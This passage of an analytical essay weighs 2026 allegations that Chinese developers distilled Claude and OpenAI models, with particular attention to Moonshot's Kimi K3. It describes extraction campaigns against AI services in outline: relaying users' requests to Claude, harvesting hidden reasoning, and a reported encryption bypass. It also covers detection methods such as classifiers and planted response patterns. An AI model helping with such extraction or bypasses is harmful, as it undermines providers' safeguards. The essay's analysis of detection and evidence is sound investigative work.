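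The second claim is that the developers trained on what they collected, and Anthropic again has evidence beyond a count. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic also reports that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic could have seen signs of the training in SenseTime's requests.

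Anthropic says the transcripts helped to train Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it knows which versions they were used for. It is more cautious about Z.ai, which it says "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training. The evidence of use therefore varies by developer, and strong evidence against one doesn't establish that another did the same.

### The accusation over Kimi K3

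The most prominent dispute began on July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, on a large scale. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's outputs.

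In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several AI experts called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Their objections address whether distillation is theft and leave open whether Moonshot used distillation. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded to the factual claim with sarcasm, writing that since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days.

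The objection works against the idea that most of K3's knowledge came from Fable, because a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes far longer than two weeks to train from scratch. But a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model quickly, as DeepSeek's published figures for R1 show. R1's fine-tuning set held about 4.3 billion tokens, so three passes come to about 13 billion, less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train the base model. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million GPU-hours for that training. At the same rate, the fine-tuning would have taken around 2,300 GPU-hours, or less than five hours on 512 GPUs. K3 has about four times as many parameters as R1, but even if it needed ten times as much computing, the run would take less than two days on the same hardware.

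Moonshot would also have needed time to collect and filter the outputs, and to test the result before launch. Fifteen days is tight but not impossible. The interval is also uncertain. In an estimate for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier and colleagues count 114 days from the end of Mythos's training in mid-February to Fable 5's release, which puts the release around June 9. That would make the interval five weeks and leave much more time for a late round of fine-tuning. Xian may have been counting from a later, wider release.

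Anthropic's September report poses a more serious problem for Kratsios's version. Anthropic reported that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the relayed requests to Claude Opus, an older line of models than Fable, and that only one distillation case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. The only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.ai, which gave up. Anthropic's records support the general charge that Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning, but not the specific charge about Fable. The 15-day objection doesn't apply to Opus, which had been available for months.

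The dates still leave some doubt about whether Moonshot trained K3 on exchanges with Anthropic's models. Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges from May through July but didn't separate those before K3's launch from those after. Its February report shows that Moonshot had collected 3.4 million exchanges long before K3. Moonshot could have used this material in K3, in the later K3.1 Pro, or in both.

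### OpenAI's later accusation against Moonshot

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called K3 "pretty good" but would not confirm that Moonshot had used distillation to make it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On September 30, however, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record it withholds from users. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that the announcement came amid rising tension between Washington and Beijing over AI.

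Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI traced the first low-level activity to July 1. On July 24 and 25 it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern, and it stopped the operation on July 28, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it wasn't clear whether all the activity was connected. It cited no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

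Most of this activity came after K3's launch on July 16, so it can explain little or nothing about the scores in K3's launch table. K3.1 Pro, which followed in October, could more plausibly have benefited. The number of prompts is small compared with Anthropic's millions, but a small set of good reasoning text can have a large effect. NovaSky fine-tuned Sky-T1 on only 17,000 examples.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts agree on the main point, that Moonshot sought a rival's hidden reasoning in the summer of 2026. The case is stronger because the two companies have separate records, but their accounts aren't fully independent, since both companies say they share information about such campaigns with other developers.

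### Uneven ability as a clue

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, which would explain K3's weak results in the British and American cyber tests. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a training set of Claude's answers would contain few answers to such requests. K3 would then match Claude on standard benchmarks but fall behind on attacks, as it did. The testers had switched off the closed models' filters, so the tests included skills that nobody could have copied through the public service.

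The explanation is coherent, but other explanations predict the same scores. A model never trained on Claude's outputs would also do badly on cyber tests if its developer had trained it mainly on mathematics, software and office work. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had a similar weakness in May, and it was also far behind on ARC-AGI-2's abstract puzzles and on translating programs between languages. Anthropic has no obvious reason to block either of those tasks, so its filters can't account for the whole pattern.

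Anthropic's own research also casts some doubt on The Decoder's suggestion. Anthropic says that distilling a frontier model can help the student model gain dangerous capabilities, including cyber capabilities, even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects. If this effect is strong, a model distilled from Claude should have gained some of the missing skill anyway. The Decoder's explanation could still hold if the effect is weak, but this warning from Anthropic would then be less persuasive.

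A Z.ai co-founder credited further training for GLM-5.3's improvement in cyber skills. Anthropic alleges that before the release Z.ai used another American laboratory's top model to solve security exercises and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. The jump in the score is consistent with either account, and both may be true, since further training can use a rival's solutions.

### Names, style and shared mistakes

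Outsiders without access to account records can look for signs in a model's answers that it was trained on a rival's outputs. The crudest sign is that the model identifies itself as ChatGPT or Claude. However, web pages contain many chatbot transcripts that include those names, so a model can learn to do this from ordinary web data even if its developer never deliberately trained it on a rival's outputs.

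If requests to Kimi were relayed to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a customer who asked Kimi for its name and got "Claude" may have been talking to Claude. Any comparison of style that uses a developer's online service carries the same risk. Testers can rule it out by running the downloaded weights on their own machines.

Anthropic says that DeepSeek selected requests from people using coding tools such as Claude Code and relayed them to Claude. Claude Code is also a common scaffold for tests, so a benchmark run through DeepSeek's service might have partly measured Claude. Nobody has shown that this happened to a published score, and CAISI's results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 could not have been affected because CAISI ran both models itself.

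A classifier offers a more systematic approach. Researchers train a program on answers from several known models until it can tell them apart by their wording and layout, and then give it the suspect's answers. How much a match proves depends on how often the classifier catches real students and how often it raises a false alarm:

$$\frac{P(\text{student} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{not} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{student})}{P(\text{not})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{student})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{not})}$$

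Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model was trained directly on a rival's outputs, and a classifier flags 95% of models trained this way and 5% of other models. A flag multiplies the odds by 19, from 0.25 to 4.75, and raises the probability to 83%. But if the classifier flags 40% of the other models instead of 5%, because their web training data contains the same chatbot answers, the odds rise only to about 0.59 and the probability to 37%. These rates are illustrative. The false-positive rate has to be measured on models that had similar web data but were not trained directly on the rival's outputs, and few developers disclose enough to identify such models.

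A model can also acquire a rival's style through a third party's data. NovaSky had GPT-4o mini rewrite Sky-T1's training examples and then published them. Any developer who uses that set is training on text that an OpenAI model wrote, without sending OpenAI a request. A developer can also choose a style, as DeepSeek did when it had people rewrite R1's first training examples in a conversational voice.

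Shared mistakes are more informative than shared style. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two unrelated models should often give different wrong answers. Suppose two models both miss 30 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If they chose among those options at random, they would agree on about 10, with a standard deviation of 2.6, and agreement on 20 would be very unlikely. In practice, some wrong options are likely choices for any model, so a tester should compare the suspected model's agreement with its rival to the agreement between unrelated pairs. Even an excess of shared mistakes may come from a common source in their training data, such as a web page with a wrong solution.

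A provider could get clearer evidence by adding a rare, harmless pattern to its model's responses and later looking for it in the downloadable model. A match would connect the collection of outputs to their use in training, which account records usually can't do. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes a September advisory in which three American agencies recommend targeted changes to a model's responses when a provider suspects distillation. Those changes could include such a pattern. Anthropic's two reports don't describe a test of this kind.

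Matching a teacher's style also doesn't show where a model's skill came from. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its confident tone but gained almost nothing in factual accuracy. A classifier could have correctly identified ChatGPT as the teacher, but that would not have explained the models' abilities.

### How much of the score distillation explains

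The accusers often treat large-scale collection as proof of a large benefit. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". A *Just Security* analysis of the same disclosures concludes that China's efficiency gains clearly did not come from engineering alone. Neither estimates how many points a model's score would drop without the disputed outputs.

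In September Anthropic reported that, in its own research, distillation brought "significant uplift" in agent work, coding and reasoning, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It gave no scores and didn't name the student model. The result makes a large benefit plausible, but the benefit to K3 or Qwen would depend on what those models could already do and how their developers used the data.

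The quantity in question is a difference between two models:

$$\Delta = S(\text{all the training data}) - S(\text{the same data without the rival's outputs})$$

Here $S$ is the benchmark score. To measure $\Delta$, the developer would retrain the model without the disputed outputs, keeping everything else the same. An outsider can't do this without the rest of the training data, and a developer that denies having used the outputs is unlikely to publish the result.

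The answer also depends on what would replace the missing data. Without a replacement, the model's score might drop a lot, but the developer could use solutions from its own earlier models or from an open-weight teacher. OpenThinker3, for instance, was trained on outputs from QwQ-32B instead of R1 and beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Claude's answers could therefore have helped a model considerably even if replacing them would have lowered its score only slightly.

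The number of exchanges collected is a poor measure of how much a model benefited from them. s1 gained nearly as much from training on 1,000 selected examples as on the full 59,000. A campaign that collected 150,000 exchanges may therefore have contributed as much as one that collected millions, particularly if much of the larger total was grading and cleaning.

DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored 26 points higher on AIME when trained by distillation than by reinforcement learning, which is a rough guide to how large $\Delta$ can be. But that model was much smaller than its teacher, and a model has less to gain from a rival's answers on tests where it already scores close to the rival. For R1, R1-Zero's score on GPQA Diamond suggests that matching o1 on that test did not require OpenAI's reasoning examples. No comparable version of K3 is public, so the same argument can't be made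 for K3.

### Interests on each side

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to the models they accuse others of copying, and cheap open-weight models compete with those products. Brockman argued in the same discussion of K3 that America's spending on computing gives it a "huge advantage" and that open-weight models aren't really free, because running them at scale takes expensive hardware. Anthropic also has a policy interest, because it supports controls on chip exports to China and says people wrongly cite the progress of Chinese laboratories as a sign that the controls have failed. If much of that progress came from distillation, it is weaker evidence against the controls.

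Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic's complaint with the company's agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright dispute over training on other people's work. The comparison is relevant to whether the complaint is consistent, but not to whether Anthropic's account records are accurate.

The American government could use the accusation of distillation to justify sanctions and tighter controls. According to ASIS International's summary of an April memo, Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign developers release products that appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Some models that score close to their rivals on some benchmarks do fall further behind on held-out tests. These larger gaps have several possible causes, so they don't establish that the developers used distillation.

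China's Commerce Ministry, which has the opposite interest, said that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and cited the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. In the same statement, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it gave no evidence. After the American agencies named six Chinese companies in September, the ministry again rejected the allegations and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique. It can consistently deny that the Chinese companies distilled American models while defending distillation as a technique.

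According to the ministry's statement, nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-weight models. They would have a commercial reason to want that access whether or not the models had been trained on Claude's outputs.
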